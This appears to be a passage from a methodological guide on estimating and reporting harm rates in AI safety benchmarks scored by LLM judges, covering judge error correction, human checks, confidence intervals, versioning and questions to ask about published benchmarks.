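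Teams sometimes set the system's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero so that reruns give the same answers. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it can change the score. If the most likely answer to each of those 50 prompts is safe, a system with a 2% harm rate at its normal setting could show no harm at temperature zero.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the normal approximation behind Miller's error bars suits benchmarks with thousands of items, but not those with fewer than a few hundred. More important for harm rates, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* points out that Miller's framework takes the judge's labels as true, so it leaves out the judge's errors.

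*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured how much a result depends on the choice of judge. Three judges labelled 141 responses to AILuminate prompts, with five wordings of the instructions and repeated runs. Overall differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average result, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. In this test and another on political text, a standard error that allowed for such choices was two to three times as large as the ordinary one.

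Scoring more items with the same judge and wording makes the interval more likely to miss the average across set-ups, because it narrows around the average for that one set-up. When Messing simulated scoring Chatbot Arena matches with one judge and one wording, the 95% intervals at 2,000 matches contained the average across all the judges and wordings only 78% of the time. That average is not the human verdict, so a wider interval that accounts for variation between judges and wordings shows how far another reasonable set-up might differ, but it can still miss the truth if all the judges share a mistake.

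The evidence is mixed on how much the wording of a judge's instructions matters. In Messing's safety test, wording alone explained less than 0.5% of the variance, but in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewording the instructions reduced agreement between the judge's labels from a kappa of 0.89 to 0.24. These results may be compatible, since a judge can flag the same share of responses under two wordings but not the same responses. Either way, publishing the exact instructions matters.

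Scoring an answer again with the same judge reveals less than collecting a new answer. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) collected three answers to each question from each model and scored every answer three times. Scores varied 1.6 to 3.1 times as much between answers as between repeated scorings of one answer, so extra answers were a better use of the budget than extra scorings.

With human checks, the interval accounts for the judge's errors, but usually not for disagreement among people. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* assumes that people agree or have already settled their differences. A team can show how much disagreement matters by recalculating the rate from a second reviewer's labels. If that reviewer rejected the "harmful" label for 12 of the 120 flagged responses that had it, and for the one unflagged response that had it, the estimate would fall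 from 2.3% to 1.6%.

| Source of uncertainty | Ordinary error bar, one answer per prompt | Error bar from reruns | Interval from human checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | Yes | No | Yes, if the team adds the ordinary error |
| Variation in the system's answers | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the team adds the ordinary error |
| Judge's errors | No | No | Yes |
| Human disagreement | No | No | Only with several labels per item |

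In the running example, the ordinary error is about 0.1 percentage points if every response has its own prompt, so adding it barely changes the interval of 1.8% to 4.5%.

### Which claims the evidence allows

| Human evidence | Permitted claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | A flagged rate only | The judge flagged 3.0% of responses |
| A random sample of flagged responses | The judge's precision and a lower estimate of harm | About 60% of flags are right (53% to 67%), so at least about 1.6% of responses are harmful |
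| Checks on another system only | A corrected rate that depends on a stated assumption | The harm rate is about 2.3% if the judge's error rates are the same on both systems |
| Random samples of flagged and unflagged responses | A harm rate with an interval | The harm rate is 2.3% (1.8% to 4.5%) |
| A random sample with no harmful responses | An upper bound, never "zero" | After 400 checks, the harm rate is probably below 0.75% |

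All these claims assume the human labels are right. If reviewers wrongly accept many of the judge's flags, even the "lower estimate" can be too high.

The rule against reporting zero also applies to harmful responses that the judge misses. If people had found none among the 200 unflagged responses, the harm rate could still be as high as about 3.3% by the rule of three.

### When there are too few checks

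A team with few or no checks can calculate the harm rate for a range of plausible error rates. With 3.0% of responses flagged, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives:

| False positive rate | Sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.2% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| 2% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% |

The range of 1.1% to 4.2% is only as reliable as the error rates the team considered, so the report has to explain where those rates came from. The range is not a confidence interval, because it has no stated probability of containing the true rate. Other teams' checks are a weak guide to those error rates. In the earlier comparison of safety judges, false positive rates ran from about 2% to 17%, but a judge that does better than chance cannot have a false positive rate above 3% here. If the rate is exactly 3%, every flag could be a false alarm, so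 a team with no checks cannot rule out a harm rate of zero.

Having people check even 50 flagged responses narrows the range. If 30 of them are harmful, the judge's precision is between about 45% and 74%, so between 1.4% and 2.2% of all responses are both flagged and harmful. Dividing by the sensitivity, the only value still assumed, at 60% to 95%, gives a harm rate between 1.4% and 3.7%.

The team can also calculate what share of harmful responses the judge would have to miss for the harm rate to exceed a chosen limit. If 1.8% of responses are both flagged and harmful, the harm rate exceeds 5% only if the judge catches less than 36% of harmful responses. That may be plausible for an untested judge, since two of the small chat models in Gao's comparison caught only 17% and 6%.

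Dobi and colleagues use a similar analysis at Pinterest, plotting the error in the measured rate against the true rate for judges of different quality. The judge's two kinds of error cancel when the true rate is

false positive rate / (miss rate + false positive rate).

For the running example's judge, the flagged rate equals the harm rate when the harm rate is 1.2 / (21 + 1.2), or 5.4%. The flagged rate is too high when harm is rarer than that and too low when it is more common. A team confident that harm is rarer than 5.4% can at least report that its flagged rate is too high.

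### Measuring the same thing again

If a team changes the system and the judge together, it cannot tell which one changed the result. Suppose the flagged rate rises from 3.0% to 3.6% after both change. The team should run the new judge on the old responses. If the new judge flags 3.6% of those too, it may explain the whole rise.

The team can keep its human labels when it changes the judge, because the labels describe the responses. It runs the new judge on the same 400 responses and recalculates the error rates with the original weights. People should also check some responses that only the new judge flags, since the old sample may contain hardly any. If the written standard changes, people also have to relabel the sample. If the system changes, they have to check responses from the new version.

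The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends recording what changed, why, and how it affected the results. Pinterest keeps numbered versions of its policies and prompts, and periodically relabels old samples so it can compare past and present rates. It retests the judge against expert labels whenever the underlying model changes, and uses fixed model versions where the provider allows it.

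Pinterest corrects its measured rate when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of it, or when the gap between the judge and people approaches the smallest change that the measure can detect. For three policies, that change is 5% to 6.5% of the average rate. At a measured rate of 0.1%, a 6% change is 0.006 percentage points, so a rise of that size in the false positive rate could look like a real increase in harm.

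Publishing an uncorrected rate the rest of the time makes sense for following a trend, because a small, constant error has little effect on changes over time. That reason for omitting the corrected rate doesn't apply to a one-off benchmark, which doesn't track a trend. In the running example, the false positive rate is 40% of the flagged rate, far above Pinterest's threshold.

### What published benchmarks report

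Few safety benchmarks come close to this standard. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 198 (94%) acknowledge uncertainty, but typically through disclaimers. Those that take practical steps mostly have several evaluators vote or report how well annotators agree, and neither method gives the judge's error rates. Only 79 benchmarks (38%) base their definitions on an established framework, regulation or outside standard, and only 72 (34%) specify which risks they leave out. Most (89%) use fixed data, which makes comparisons easier, but many don't document what could make a score vary between runs.

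One of their case studies is AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. It reports a refusal rate of 89% with no interval. Its makers checked the judge against people and found a kappa of 0.86. They named the judge as GPT-4o but did not fully record its settings.

That kappa doesn't show whether the judge overcounts or undercounts refusals. Suppose the checked responses resembled the whole benchmark and each was either a refusal or not. If all the disagreements were in the same direction, the refusal rate according to people could be as low as 86% or as high as 91%.

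Yu and colleagues recommend recording the judge's version, prompts and scoring rules word for word, and calling the result an observed frequency instead of a probability. They also suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in actual use. This suggestion is less convincing for harm rates, because a judge with many false alarms can inflate the measured rate, and hostile prompts draw harmful responses more often than ordinary prompts do.

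### Questions to ask about someone else's benchmark

- Did people check any of the labels? If not, the headline number is a flagged rate, whatever the report calls it.
- What standard did they apply, and would a stricter or more lenient reading change the result?
- Did the checks come from a random sample of this system's responses? Error rates from another system, or from deliberately difficult examples, may not apply.
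- How many harmful responses did people find among those the judge had passed? If the answer is none or one, the number of misses is very uncertain. If nobody looked, the report cannot give an upper limit on harm.
- Is the judge's false positive rate lower than its flagged rate? If it isn't, as in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, the published error rates cannot describe these responses.
- Does the interval include the judge's errors? A margin of a tenth of a point from a few hundred human checks almost certainly leaves them out.
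- In a comparison, how much would the judge's false positive rate have to differ between the systems to reverse their order, and did anyone measure it on both?
- How many judges, instructions and methods did the team try before choosing the ones it reported?
- Who paid for the work? Messing, for example, discloses that MLCommons, which makes AILuminate, funded the study.
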